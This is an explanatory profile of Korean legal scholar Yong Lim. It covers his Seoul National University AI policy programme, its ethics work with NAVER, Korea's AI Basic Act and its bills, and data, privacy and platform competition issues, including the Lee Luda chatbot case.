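# Yong Lim on Korean AI law, regulation and competition policy

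## Yong Lim and the Seoul National University AI Policy Initiative

Yong Lim (임용) is a Korean legal scholar who works on competition law, consumer protection, data and AI governance. Lim teaches at Seoul National University School of Law and directs the university's AI Policy Initiative (SAPI), a research and policy programme that began in 2017. Lim writes and speaks about how Korea should regulate AI, how the law should treat personal data and digital platforms, and where in AI firms might gain market power, the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing customers to rivals. Lim wrote much of this work with co-authors.

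Lim practised law at Kim & Chang, a Seoul law firm, before joining academia, according to Competition Policy International's short biography, *Yong Lim*. Lim took a first law degree at Seoul National University and a master's at Harvard Law School, then spent 2010 to 2017 on a Harvard doctorate. Seoul National University's faculty page, *Yong Lim*, lists an assistant professorship from 2015, two years before the doctorate ended, and an associate professorship from 2019. Lim was director of international affairs at the Korea Competition Law Association until 2019 and then its executive director until 2021. The OECD's profile, *Yong Lim*, also lists membership of the OECD expert group on AI, data and privacy.

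The university's page and the OECD's both still list Lim as an associate professor, but neither is dated, so they might not reflect a recent promotion. Newspapers and event listings use "Professor Lim" only as a form of address.

Little in Lim's career before 2017 concerns AI. Work on data probably led Lim to the subject. Lim's doctoral thesis was about antitrust and digitized personal information, and a lawyer who has spent years on what companies may do with personal data could easily move on to the AI systems they build from it. This is an inference from the order of the work, and Lim does not give this explanation. By 2024, Lim was writing about Korean AI governance as a whole, in the co-authored article *A Tough Balancing Act* (2024), and speaking at the OECD about market power in AI.

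Korea splits these subjects among several authorities, three of which matter for Lim's work. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) makes general AI policy. It issued the 2020 national ethics guidelines, described in the OECD's *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics* entry, and administers the AI Basic Act, Korea's general AI statute, in force since 22 January 2026. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) enforces competition law. One of its newer problems is the worry, reported by Yeo (2026) in *담합이요?* ("Collusion?"), that companies using AI to set prices could end up with something like a cartel without ever agreeing on one. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the privacy authority, enforces the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA).

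### SAPI and its directors

SAPI belongs to the university's Center for Law and Economics. It holds an annual conference and a series of colloquia, and it publishes reports, including an activity report for 2017 to 2020 and joint reports with the internet company NAVER. The Center for Trustworthy AI's *Conferences* page lists a July 2025 colloquium on the European Union's AI Act and its risk-based approach, another the same month on generative AI, free speech and democracy, and a 2026 talk by Erin Egan of Meta on becoming a "top 3 AI power".

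Sources differ on Lim's title at SAPI. Seoul National University lists Lim as director since 2017, the OECD as co-founder and director, and Competition Policy International as co-director. The other co-director was Haksoo Ko, a professor at the same law school who holds both a law degree and an economics doctorate from Columbia and teaches law and economics, data privacy and AI law. The OECD's *Haksoo Ko* profile and SisaIN's speaker page, *고학수 KO, Haksoo*, both give Ko that title. Most likely, Lim and Ko ran SAPI together and people sometimes shortened "co-director" to "director". Ko is also the most likely co-founder, but the OECD names no second founder, and its profile of Ko mentions only the co-directorship.

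Ko then left for government to chair the PIPC for a three-year term and returned to the university in October 2025, as Ko recounts in *Initial Principal Investigator's Message*. The term must therefore have begun around October 2022. In the message, Ko discusses returning to research at the Center for Trustworthy AI, a separate university centre, but does not say whether this return included resuming the SAPI post.

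So for three years the head of Korea's privacy authority was someone with whom Lim had run a policy programme. That is not evidence that either influenced the other's decisions. It is worth knowing, though, when reading what Lim has written on privacy regulation, and it says something about how small the circle of Korean AI law is. (Another member of that circle, Sangchul Park, appears beside Lim in a faculty list of Seoul National University, and searches for one tend to turn up the other.)

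### The work with NAVER

SAPI's best-documented project is its work with NAVER. NAVER runs Korea's main search engine and in 2021 announced HyperCLOVA, a large language model for Korean. It began consulting SAPI in 2018 about the effects of AI on society, and its staff attended SAPI's conferences and seminars. These exchanges led to a set of AI ethics principles, which NAVER and SAPI presented in February 2021.

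NAVER describes the drafting of the principles in the *NAVER-SAPI AI Report*, whose Korean original appeared in November 2021. In early February 2020, SAPI gave the company reference material and advised it to base the principles on the values that matter most to NAVER, gathering opinions inside and outside the company during the process. NAVER's policy research department then worked with SAPI on a study of the company's technology, services and corporate philosophy, and that study became the basis for the text.

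NAVER's technical leaders reviewed a draft in November 2020. One clause promised the design of "a reliable and safe service", but the Korean word for "reliable" can also mean "trustworthy", which many people regard as the final goal of AI ethics rather than one item on a list. After long discussion with SAPI, NAVER changed the clause to "Accounting for safety in service design". The change fixed the ambiguity, as NAVER says, but it also weakened the promise, because taking safety into account is less than delivering a safe and reliable service.

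Final revisions followed in late 2020. On 3 February 2021 NAVER and SAPI held an online meeting for employees nominated by executives a month earlier. The two organisations announced the principles in a public webinar on 17 February. NAVER reports no changes resulting from the employees' meeting. In its account of the drafting, it mentions technical leaders, staff and outside policy experts but no users or consumer groups.

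NAVER's five principles vary in how firmly they bind it. In the first, the company commits to human-centred values and acknowledges that AI, like other technology, is fallible and needs continuous improvement. On diversity, NAVER says it will "endeavor" to build AI that does not discriminate unjustly, which allows distinctions it can reasonably justify. On explanation, NAVER accepts a duty to tell users how its AI services work, in terms they can follow, when they ask or when the need arises. But it weighs this duty against convenience because it feared that too much explanation would make services worse to use. It also reserves the right to vary the method and depth of explanation with the context.

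In the safety principle, which has the firmest wording, NAVER says it "will" design services that do not harm people at any stage. The explanatory text limits this to threats to life and physical harm, so the principle does not clearly cover a chatbot that misleads or distresses someone. NAVER also commits to trying to exceed legal privacy requirements and build in data protection from the design stage. The preamble applies the principles to everyone who works at NAVER. The text does not provide for penalties, a complaints procedure or an outside audit.

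NAVER and SAPI had started work on the principles well before a controversy over the AI chatbot Iruda put AI ethics in the Korean news in early 2021, ETNews noted in its report on the webinar, though the timing made the principles look like a response. Lim told the audience that announcing principles was a first step and that working out how to implement them mattered more. Lim also expected many startups to copy the principles once leading companies had drawn them up through trial and error. Another speaker, Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University, argued that industry should set and apply its own principles instead of having the government tighten regulation. Lim's quoted remarks support companies writing principles but do not argue that these should take the place of tighter regulation.

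The hope about startups was optimistic, as NAVER more or less admitted in the November 2021 report. The company wrote that startups could not realistically afford to work with outside experts as it had, and it planned a programme to share its experience with them.

Most of that report describes NAVER's technology, from machine translation to delivery robots, with the ethics chapter near the end. In a foreword written as SAPI's director, Lim said that "finding the 'right' answer from the start would be an impossible task" and that societies have always reached acceptable arrangements for new technologies by trial and error. Lim added that trustworthy governance of AI is a job for society as a whole, not only for the companies that use it, and that it should leave room for creativity without damaging solidarity among people. This is a general outlook more than a policy, but it is an early signed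 statement by Lim on the subject. Its preference for learning by experience over settling everything in advance bears directly on when the law should step in.

NAVER and SAPI followed up with a joint case-study report, whose Korean original NAVER (2023) dates to 30 December 2022. In it they reviewed three services in light of the principles. One was a search feature that let children question three-dimensional dinosaurs and get answers from NAVER's encyclopedia, with the source shown. The other two were versions of CLOVA CareCall, an automated telephone service. The earlier version made 1.3 million calls for 18 local governments to check people for COVID-19 symptoms. The later one calls older people who live alone, chats with them about meals and sleep, and alerts a local official if something seems wrong. By October 2022, 38 local governments were using it.

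The principles conflict in this last service. Users should know that they are talking to a machine, but NAVER reasoned that constant reminders would spoil the emotional comfort the calls are meant to give. As a compromise, the local official explains the service when the user signs up, and the system identifies itself as an AI in the course of natural conversation rather than at every turn. It avoids remarks that imply a body, and if someone asks its age, it replies that it is an AI and has none. NAVER also asks for separate consent to process health information, and it deliberately keeps what the system remembers from earlier calls rather vague, so that the system seems familiar but not intrusive.

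That is real applied ethics, and more useful than the principles alone. The evaluation is weaker. The report responds to the objection that a machine caller might deepen loneliness with tests and a survey in Haeundae, a district of Busan, where 94.9% of the older respondents wanted to keep the service and 89.9% felt comforted by it. Those figures measure how people felt about the calls, not whether the calls left them less isolated. The company that built the services also co-wrote the assessment, and none of the ethics chapters finds that a service fell short of a principle.

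NAVER has since made the principles part of its internal procedures. The company consults on the ethics of its AI services, a process it presents in Futurium's *AI for people*. Its AI Safety Center now manages the text of the principles, which NAVER (2021) first published.

SAPI's independence is harder to judge from this. The collaboration is public, since NAVER and SAPI both put their names on the reports, but any funding behind it is not. NAVER's account of the drafting describes SAPI's work but mentions no fee, grant or contract, so it does not show whether NAVER paid SAPI. The university has other links with the company. According to AIIS's *Timeline*, the university's AI Institute co-held the February 2021 webinar, and a memorandum for a joint "SNU-NAVER Hyperscale AI Center" followed in May. But the institute, where Ko was an associate director, is a separate body from SAPI, and the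 agreement gives no information about SAPI's budget.

NAVER's relationship with SAPI has lasted. In December 2024 NAVER presented its AI safety policy at a United Nations event in Geneva on human rights and new technologies, and Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shares AI Safety Policy Cases at the UN* names SAPI as a co-host. In its own notice of the event, *For AI that will positively benefit our lives* (2024), NAVER again credited SAPI with co-developing the principles. Lim may also have worked with other companies. The OECD profile says that he has helped industry set up guardrails and processes for AI and for extended reality (virtual and augmented reality), but it doesn't name any firms.

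### The Seoul AI Policy Conference

SAPI reaches a wider public through its annual Seoul AI Policy Conference. It organised the 2025 conference, held on 21 August, with the Center for Trustworthy AI (Center for Trustworthy AI, *Seoul AI Policy Conference 2025*, 2025). The centre describes its work as research across engineering, the humanities and the social sciences on making AI systems more trustworthy (Center for Trustworthy AI, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*).

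That year's headlines in the Center for Trustworthy AI's *Media* list covered coexistence in the age of AI, the social conflicts that AI causes, and whether AI in the courtroom is an opportunity or a risk. The courtroom question was topical because the Korean judiciary had set up a committee on the use of AI in trials that April. None of the headlines includes a remark by Lim. The nearest one that does is from 14 August 2024, when ZDNet headlined an article with Lim's statement that Korea should lead global AI governance.

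The twelfth panel of the 2026 conference, on open data and open models, had the usual mix of guests: legal and computing scholars from American universities, and Hwayoung Lee of LG AI Research, the Korean conglomerate's AI laboratory. The scholars included Daryl Lim of Penn State, who also comments on Korea's AI Basic Act and shares only a surname with Yong Lim. According to Penn State Dickinson Law's announcement, *Associate Dean Daryl Lim speaks at Seoul AI Policy Conference*, he planned to argue that disputes over AI and copyright tend to start with the finished model or its output, after developers have already made many of the legally important decisions about where to get works, whether to keep copies and whether to pass them on in new datasets. On this view, an open dataset or model is of limited use to people who want to build on it unless they can verify where the material came from.

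## Promotion and regulation in Korea's AI law

Lim's article on Korean AI legislation, *A Tough Balancing Act*, appeared in July 2024, five months before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. Lim wrote it with Do Hyun Park of the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology and Eunjung Cho of ETH Zurich, and all three contributed equally. They argue that Korea wanted both growth and safety from its AI policy, and that these aims had begun to pull its bills in opposite directions.

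### How promotion came first

Promotion came first in Korea's AI policy. In 2016 the science ministry and other ministries drew up a master plan for "intelligent information technologies". Government reports in 2018 and 2019 focused on developing the technology and gave much less attention to its ethics. The national AI strategy of December 2019 was the first government initiative to deal specifically with AI's effects on society, and the national ethical standards followed a year later. Their three principles and ten requirements were conventional, but the government also included the aim of "creating a self-regulatory environment" and of sparing research and industry from constraints. The three authors see this aim as part of a "promote-first, regulate-later approach" that has continued ever since. The aim is good evidence of that approach because it appears in a document about ethics,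 not industrial policy.

*A Tough Balancing Act* argues that officials used incentives, administrative guidance and direct talks to steer companies' self-regulation towards the government's goals, and that the resemblance between companies' internal rules and official guidance shows their influence. But the resemblance does not prove influence. According to the paper, the Korean standards largely followed guidance from around the world, so companies and ministries may have copied the same sources. Kakao, which runs Korea's main messaging app, published its algorithm ethics charter in January 2018, almost three years before the national standards. The guidebooks that the government later began issuing for particular industries are better evidence that it steered companies.

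The government drafted a Robot Ethics Charter in 2007, but hardly anyone discussed it, perhaps because most Korean robots were in factories, where the public never encountered them. The charter was still a draft in 2024. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, which left the public shocked but mostly fascinated. The scandal over Iruda (also written Lee Luda), which launched in December 2020, showed people what could go wrong. The three authors credit the AlphaGo match and the Iruda scandal, rather than any change of government, with moving the debate.

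The evidence for this claim comes from policy documents and press coverage rather than opinion surveys, so it is plausible but not proven. The dates also complicate it a little, because a bill with "ethical responsibility" in its title reached the Assembly in July 2020, five months before Lee Luda launched. The scandal probably sped up a change that was already under way.

### Bills with two aims

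The first two bills with AI in their titles, from September and November 2019, aimed to promote the industry. Both lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2020. Nine more bills on AI and related technology followed between July 2020 and November 2021. By the end of that period, their sponsors disagreed about whether to use ex-ante rules, which apply before anyone uses a product or comes to harm, or ex-post enforcement, which follows a harm or a violation.

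The Act on Artificial Intelligence, a bill of July 2021, leaned heavily towards promotion. Nearly three-quarters of its text concerned the development and use of AI. The bill required developers only to "endeavor" to make AI trustworthy and contained no sanction for those who failed to meet its governance provisions.

Four months later came the Act on Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence, which imposed specific duties on developers and operators and gave rights to users. Its sponsors took the idea of high-risk AI in a direction comparable to the European Union's AI Act. They listed seven categories:

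- human life
- biometric identification
- major infrastructure such as transport, water and electricity
- hiring, job placement and personnel evaluation
- essential services such as emergency response and loan ratings
- state powers such as investigation and prosecution
- immigration, asylum and border control

A 2022 bill kept the high-risk category but reduced operators' obligations to notification. It also adopted the principle of "preferential permission and ex-post regulation", which means allowing a new technology first and dealing with its harms later. The wording came from a general law on administrative regulation. Legislators carried the principle into a consolidated bill in 2023. Industry objected to the bill's high-risk duties, civil society groups objected to the principle, and the bill stalled.

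Another 2023 bill, on AI accountability and regulation, also included preferential permission, even though it added high-risk categories, widened the list of prohibitions and proposed criminal penalties for developing or using prohibited AI. *A Tough Balancing Act* calls this combination incongruous. A legislature can ban some uses and permit everything else by default, so the provisions do not strictly contradict each other. But if a use was high-risk and not banned, an official could cite one clause in favour of caution and another in favour of permission.

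Under the July 2021 bill, a company that sells software for scoring job applicants would have to try to make the software trustworthy, with no penalty for failing. Under the November 2021 bill, the software would be high-risk, so the company would have legal duties. Under the 2022 bill, if hiring stayed on the list, those duties would shrink to notification. The 2023 bill with criminal penalties extended the earlier categories, so hiring presumably remained high-risk, but the company's staff would risk prosecution only if the software fell under a prohibition.

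### What the AI Basic Act requires

The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. Legislators had merged 19 bills into it, and they backed it across party lines during the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law, according to Kyoungjin Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. They settled the old dispute by putting promotion and regulation in one statute. Lawmakers say 80–90% of it concerns promotion, according to Seungmin Helen Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

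Legislators amended the Act twice before it took effect, in October 2025 and on 20 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists three inserted articles in the amended text. One covers help with the cost of using AI products and services, and the other two cover AI research institutes. None concerns the duties of companies that make AI. The presidential body called the National AI Committee in the original Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025) is now the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy.

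Those duties depend largely on whether a system counts as high-impact AI, the term the Act uses instead of "high-risk". Under Article 2, in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a system qualifies if it can significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area. The areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, student assessment, decisions about public services, and judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring.

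On a plain reading, then, the company with the hiring software has a good deal to do. It must check in advance whether the software is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If it is, the company must:

- manage risks
- plan how to explain results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as is technically feasible
- protect users
- put people in charge of oversight
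- keep records of all this

It must also tell users beforehand that the product runs on high-impact AI.

Under Article 35, the company "shall endeavor" to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, a phrase also used in the July 2021 bill. A company that skips the assessment faces no order or fine, but it has a commercial reason to comply because state agencies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

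The ministry's guidelines, however, limit high-impact hiring to "fully automated" hiring, as Sangchul Park (2026) reports in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. (Sangchul Park is not the Do Hyun Park who co-wrote the 2024 article.) If a recruiter reads the scores and makes the decision, the software probably falls outside the category, and almost nothing in the previous two paragraphs applies to its maker. This leaves an obvious gap, because a recruiter who accepts every score without thinking is still a human in the process. The ministry has said that few systems now in use qualify as high-impact, apart from highly automated self-driving cars.

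The Act would do little for job applicants even if hiring software were fully automated, because of how the ministry interprets two terms. The Act puts duties on "AI business operators" and protects "users", meaning those who receive an AI product or service. Park follows the software from its developer, through a reseller, to an employer who uses it on applicants.

| Party | EU AI Act | AI Basic Act, as the ministry reads it |
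|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider, with high-risk duties | Business operator, with high-impact duties |
| Reseller | Distributor, with light duties | Business operator, with high-impact duties |
| Employer | Deployer, with high-risk duties | User, whom the Act protects |
| Job applicant | Affected person, whom the Act protects | Not a user; only the impact assessment covers applicants |

So a small reseller may owe protection to a large employer, while the employer owes the applicant nothing under this law. The guidelines recommend some attention to affected people, but Park finds no basis for that in the statute. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge could well decide that an employer who uses AI is an operator after all.

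Four civil society groups (2024), including the lawyers' association Minbyun, had raised this problem in an opinion on the 11 bills pending that October. They asked whether a hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients would be an operator or a user, and what status the patient would have. They wanted rights for everyone affected by an AI decision. Only one bill provided rights to an explanation and to object for people subject to high-risk AI, but it gave those rights to "users".

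Industry dislikes the wording too. The technology trade association CCIA (2025) called the term "AI business operator" too broad and asked the ministry to define users as the end users of a product, not the businesses that build AI into their own services. This is the most convincing criticism of the Act because Park, CCIA and the four groups all object to how the law divides these roles, even though they want quite different amounts of regulation.

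Providers of generative AI services must tell users that the service uses generative AI and must mark its output. A label or logo is enough within the service, but content that users download or share needs a watermark, which people must be able to see or hear if the content is a realistic deepfake. These duties do not apply to someone who merely uses a tool to make a deepfake. Lee therefore argues that the Act would not protect victims of sexual images made with a service like xAI's Grok. Other Korean law punishes making such images for distribution with up to five years in prison.

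Penalties under the Act are small. The ministry can order a company to correct or suspend a service, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), compared with €35 million under the EU's act. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, until January 2027 or later, during which it will impose no fines and investigate only serious cases such as deaths or human rights abuses.

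The civil society groups believed that duties without real penalties were bound to be ineffective. Industry complains about cost and uncertainty. At an Assembly hearing in February 2025, the head of an internet companies' association asked for regulation in stages, and Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* included a call for a grace period of two to three years. Lee cites a December 2025 survey in which 98% of 101 Korean AI startups did not feel ready to comply. The startups were not entirely to blame, since the government issued the final enforcement decree on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect.

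The think tank ITIF, in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), approves of the promotion chapters but objects to broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". ITIF adds in the Korean edition that compute thresholds, labels and high-impact designations create more paperwork than accountability. The civil society groups would agree that the duties lack force, but they would want penalties added rather than rules removed.

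### Did the legislature weigh the costs?

Korea has often borrowed proven laws from abroad, but the three authors ended their article by saying they expected the Assembly to "carefully consider the merits and costs of any proposal" on AI rather than simply adopt another jurisdiction's framework.

Park, whom they thank for comments on the article, gives a less flattering account, in which the science ministry modelled the law on the EU's because a general AI statute would extend its authority and because it needed support from activists and progressive lawmakers. The ministry's main concern was speed. Members of the responsible committee wanted to be first with an AI law, though only three of the twenty had a background in science or technology. They passed two largely overlapping provisions on labelling AI output, which Park attributes to a drafting error.

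Park's account of the ministry's motives is best read as one participant's interpretation. Park advised the ministry against the EU approach in 2021, later led the drafting of a proposal that became the prototype for the government's amendment plan, and sits on the presidential council that adopted it.

It is easier to confirm that the law was rushed. A senior ministry official told Asia Economy, in *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*, that the government had decided to "enact the law first and supplement it later". The chair of the Assembly's judiciary committee had said much the same when the bill went through the committee. Government bills also need a regulatory impact assessment, a formal study of costs, but Korean agencies often avoid it by having legislators introduce their bills. In the previous Assembly, the ministry had one of its agencies draft the AI law, and legislators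 then introduced the bills.

However, the Act has no list of prohibited uses, one of the main features of the EU's law, and its fines are tiny by comparison. Its drafters took the term "high-impact" from a Canadian bill that expired, and part of the rule on the most powerful models from a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. Yang Seung-yeop (2025) describes the Act as a mix of the European model, built around basic rights, and the American one, built around industry, with somewhat more weight on industry.

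Legislators also dropped the principle of preferential permission after the National Human Rights Commission and civil society groups criticized it. The four groups say legislators removed it during the Assembly that ended in 2024, while Park says they did so during the next one. Both could be right, because two of the new Assembly's bills brought the principle back.

The forecast was right about copying and mostly wrong about weighing costs. Departures from the EU's law do not show that anyone compared merits and costs, because bargaining between ministries, activists and companies would produce them too. The more careful work came after the vote, when the ministry set up a team of about 80 experts to write the detailed rules and used those rules to narrow the law. The presidential council concluded that the Act itself needed changing, and told the ministry to replace "users" with "affected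 persons" and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. By early 2026 the ministry had a task force on the amendments.

Korea passed the statute first and left its problems for later, in a way applying preferential permission to the law itself. That may suit a technology that changes quickly. But it moved much of the balancing of promotion and regulation from elected legislators to a ministry, which is not what the three authors predicted.

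### International norms and domestic law

Meanwhile, Korea was helping to write international norms on AI. It chaired the expert group that drafted the OECD AI Principles of 2019. In 2020, Korea and UNESCO held the Asia-Pacific consultation on the draft of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which 193 states adopted the next year. Korea joined the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in November 2023, and co-hosted the next one in Seoul in May 2024.

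*A Tough Balancing Act* explains that Korea could help write international AI norms without changing its promotion-first policy at home, because the norms were mostly voluntary and had no effective means of enforcement. Taking part also let Korea question strict obligations meant to prevent risks that some considered ill-defined.

The Act only partly undermines this argument. Park links one of its binding rules, Article 32, to the declarations from the British and Seoul summits, so at least one voluntary commitment now has a counterpart in domestic law. Article 32 requires developers of very powerful AI systems to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents and report to the ministry. But neither declaration forced Korea to legislate, and the rule placed little burden on Korean companies. It applies only to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ computing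 operations, use state-of-the-art technology and pose broad risks. When Park wrote in early 2026, no Korean model had reached that amount of computing.

Other kinds of foreign influence probably mattered more. The EU's law served as a model, although Korea had no duty to follow it, and the ministry plans to revise its impact assessment guideline once the EU publishes its own template. American technology companies pressed for clearer definitions and lighter duties, and the Korean government listened partly because of the alliance and the risk of a trade dispute. The 2024 argument still explains why it was easy for Korea to take part in international forums, but not why the domestic law changed.

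Lim appears to have said little in public about the Act since it passed, in Korean or in English. The August 2024 remark about Korea leading global AI governance is the closest, but it came four months before the vote and does not show whether Lim approves of the law.

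## Personal data and digital platforms

Lim's Harvard thesis on antitrust and personal data was called *The Rules of the Game in a New World*, according to Competition Policy International's biography. Two of the main disputes about applying antitrust (competition law) to personal data are whether holding data gives a firm market power and whether a loss of privacy can count as harm to competition.

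### When data matters to competition

Data gives a firm market power only if rivals can't easily get similar data. A food delivery company with records of what a district orders every evening can plan better than a newcomer, but the advantage is small if the newcomer can soon collect similar records or if fast couriers matter more than data.

Lim described a real case from this industry on a mid-2021 panel, transcribed in Competition Policy International's *Regulating Online Platforms*. In December 2020 the KFTC ruled on a merger between Korea's two leading food delivery services and required the buyer, Delivery Hero Korea, to sell its existing business. One issue, Lim said, was that the merged firm might use its information to get ahead in neighbouring markets, such as shared restaurant kitchens.

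Haksoo Ko, then Lim's co-director at SAPI, was more cautious on another panel, summarised in Competition Policy International's *Towards a Competition Enabling Framework in Asia Pacific* (2022). Ko thought it was too early for a coherent theory of how data affects competition. He said a company with much more data than its rivals can build a better AI model, but may need many other things to gain an edge. His view is compatible with the KFTC's worry about the merger, which concerned one use of data in one market and did not depend on a general theory.

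Privacy is harder to fit into competition law. The usual approach treats it as part of a service's quality. If users have nowhere else to go, a firm can collect more information about them for the same service, much as a monopolist raises its price. Sang-Seung Yi, an economist on Ko's panel, explained why authorities struggle to test for this. They normally decide which products compete by asking what would happen if the price rose by 5 to 10 percent, but this doesn't work for the many online services that are free, because a percentage increase on a price of zero is still zero. They can ask about a small drop in quality instead, but they often lack the data, and it is hard to find one measure of quality for a platform with many changing services.

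The quality approach also faces objections of principle. *The New Antitrust/Data Privacy Law Interface* (2021), a Yale Law Journal essay, calls it incomplete because privacy law is now a separate field whose rules may conflict with antitrust. The American Antitrust Institute's *Privacy Antitrust* (2021) argues that even perfectly competitive markets would not protect privacy as well as people want, so stretching antitrust to protect it could weaken antitrust. Economides and Lianos take the other side. They model platforms that require people to give up personal information to use a product, and they find economic harm even when users know exactly what their privacy is worth, because the requirement stops a market for that information from forming.

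The most workable way to choose between competition law and privacy law is probably to look at what caused the loss. Competition law can help if a firm is able to take more data because its users have no alternative. When every firm in a crowded market takes too much because users can't see what is happening, privacy law is the better tool.

### Ownership, portability and privacy

The OECD profile lists data ownership, data portability and privacy among the subjects of Lim's publications. A privacy right would let a phone customer object if the operator sold their call records, a portability right would let the customer have a copy sent to another company, and ownership would let the customer charge for the records.

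In *Reforming Data Protection Law* (2018), Lim's colleague Sangchul Park defined data ownership as the ability to trade data for something of value, such as a free or discounted service, and to take the data back by returning that value. Being able to take it back is unusual for property, since someone who sells a car can't normally undo the sale.

In November 2019 the lawmaker Kim Se-yeon proposed adding data to the Civil Act's definition of "things", which already covered electricity. Jung, Son and Choi (2020), in *If Data Were Legally a "Thing," Corporate Users Could Be Charged*, reported that Kim's office saw data ownership as a source of income for people who lose their jobs to robots. Professor Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, who helped plan the bill, wanted data ownership to be narrower than real estate ownership and limited to data with suitable features. The reporters did not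 expect the bill to pass soon.

Data portability has progressed further. The Assembly added a right to it when it amended PIPA in February 2023, though this right took effect later than most of the other amendments (Chambers, *Second Major Amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act*, 2023). The PIPC is extending the right by sector, starting with health care and telecommunications in 2025 and adding energy, employment and leisure in 2026. It plans to add welfare, transport, real estate and distribution in 2027.

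According to Asia Business Daily's *The Era of MyData*, the EU had four aims when it introduced its own portability right: more control for individuals, free movement of data within Europe, more choice and competition between digital services, and innovation. Of these, only individual control closely resembles a privacy aim.

Lim was wary of data portability as a competition measure, at least in 2021. On the panel, Lim listed it among requirements that change what consumers expect from every company, even when the law applies only to the largest. Rivals then face higher costs, and startups find it harder to enter. A rule meant to help people leave a big platform could therefore burden the small firms they might move to. Lim gave no evidence of how large this effect is. A common format for transferring data might make it cheaper for small firms to take on new customers. Lim did not discuss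 ownership on the panel.

### The Lee Luda case

In January 2020 the Assembly amended PIPA to let companies process pseudonymised data without consent for purposes including scientific research. Such data can identify a person only when combined with other information. Civic groups called the changes "personal information theft legislation". The case of the chatbot Lee Luda, discussed in the previous section, soon showed how broadly companies might try to interpret the new rules.

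ScatterLab, a Korean startup, gave its chatbot Lee Luda the persona of a 20-year-old female student. According to *A Tough Balancing Act*, the company had collected user IDs and messaging-app conversations through its other services without proper consent. It trained a language model on the conversations so that the chatbot could understand what people wrote, and it built a database of sentences from the conversations of women in their twenties. When a user typed something, the chatbot looked for a suitable reply in the database and sent the whole sentence, so a stranger could receive words that a real woman had written in a private chat.

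Lee Luda attracted hundreds of thousands of users in less than a month. After people criticised it for making sexist and other toxic remarks and for disclosing personal data, ScatterLab suspended the service and later scrapped the model. The PIPC began investigating in January 2021, and that April it fined the company and ordered corrective measures.

The PIPC rejected the scientific-research exemption for two reasons. ScatterLab had not done enough to pseudonymise the conversations, and using a chatbot to send the public whole sentences from them was not scientific research. The second reason applies to the database, but it is less clear whether it applies to the training. A company that pseudonymised its data properly and used it only to train a model might therefore have had a defence.

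The second version of the chatbot, launched in October 2022, was closer to that. Lee Luda 2.0 composes replies from individual words instead of retrieving whole sentences, and the three authors think it is "more likely to qualify" for the exemption. Their caution is sensible, because the new design addresses the PIPC's objection to publishing people's sentences but not the poor pseudonymisation, and generative models can still repeat passages from their training data. ScatterLab also wrote new privacy and ethics policies and added a system to detect abusive conversations and penalise users for them. It reported that 99.78% of the test version's output was non-toxic on average, but that figure doesn't measure privacy.

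The people in the database lost their privacy because a small company used their conversations without asking properly, not because it had market power. More competition between chatbots would not have protected them, and might have made things worse by giving more companies a reason to want the same data. The case supports the American Antitrust Institute's argument for leaving most privacy problems to privacy law.

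The case also shows that Korea could act against an AI company before it had a general AI law. The three authors call it the first time Korean authorities treated a failure of AI governance as a violation of existing law. But the PIPC could act only after people's private sentences had reached the public, the usual weakness of ex-post enforcement.

### Lim's views on platform regulation

Lim's most detailed public comments on the regulation of Korean platforms come from the 2021 panel. Lim said that enforcement had picked up since 2020, although people thought it was lax. In autumn 2020 the KFTC decided cases about NAVER's real estate, shopping and video services. It found that NAVER had restricted multi-homing (the use of several platforms at once) and had manipulated its search algorithms to favour its own services, which Lim described as self-preferencing. NAVER challenged the decisions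 in court, and the cases were still pending when Lim spoke. Kakao faced a similar allegation that its taxi app favoured its own taxis.

Lim summarised the KFTC's findings but did not say whether they were right. SAPI had presented its AI principles with NAVER a few months earlier, so Lim had some connection to the company.

The KFTC also wanted a new law, the Online Platform Transaction Fairness Act, which it had proposed in September 2020. It would have required platforms to tell the businesses that use them, in writing, how they promote products and when they favour their own, and to give notice before changing the terms. Dae-sik Hong of Sogang University, another member of the panel, said the law would cover at least 50 companies, including fast-growing startups, and that existing law was sufficient.

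Lim objected on more practical grounds: platforms update their algorithms all the time, and the bill could have forced them to announce each important change in advance. Announcing a security fix might help attackers, and explaining a new ranking method might help sellers manipulate it. Smaller platforms, the ones most likely to challenge the leaders, would be hit hardest. Lim acknowledged that the KFTC was aware of these problems.

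Lim also thought that laws aimed at a few large companies would affect many more, because barriers between digital markets were falling and firms from neighbouring markets now competed with one another. Ko gave the example of Kakao's messaging app, which also handles payments and so could come under financial regulation as well. The falling barriers complicate the worry about data in the food delivery merger, because a platform that takes its data into a new market may gain an unfair advantage there but may also be the strongest new competitor that market has had for years.

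Lim warned about the combined effect of overlapping rules and agencies, and the problem persists. Money Today's *Coupang Fines, Criminal Complaints, and Investigations Simultaneous* (2026) describes a September 2026 seminar where experts called for overlapping regulation to be cleaned up, while the online retailer Coupang faced fines, criminal complaints and investigations at once. One of the hosts was a free-enterprise institute, so this criticism was to be expected.

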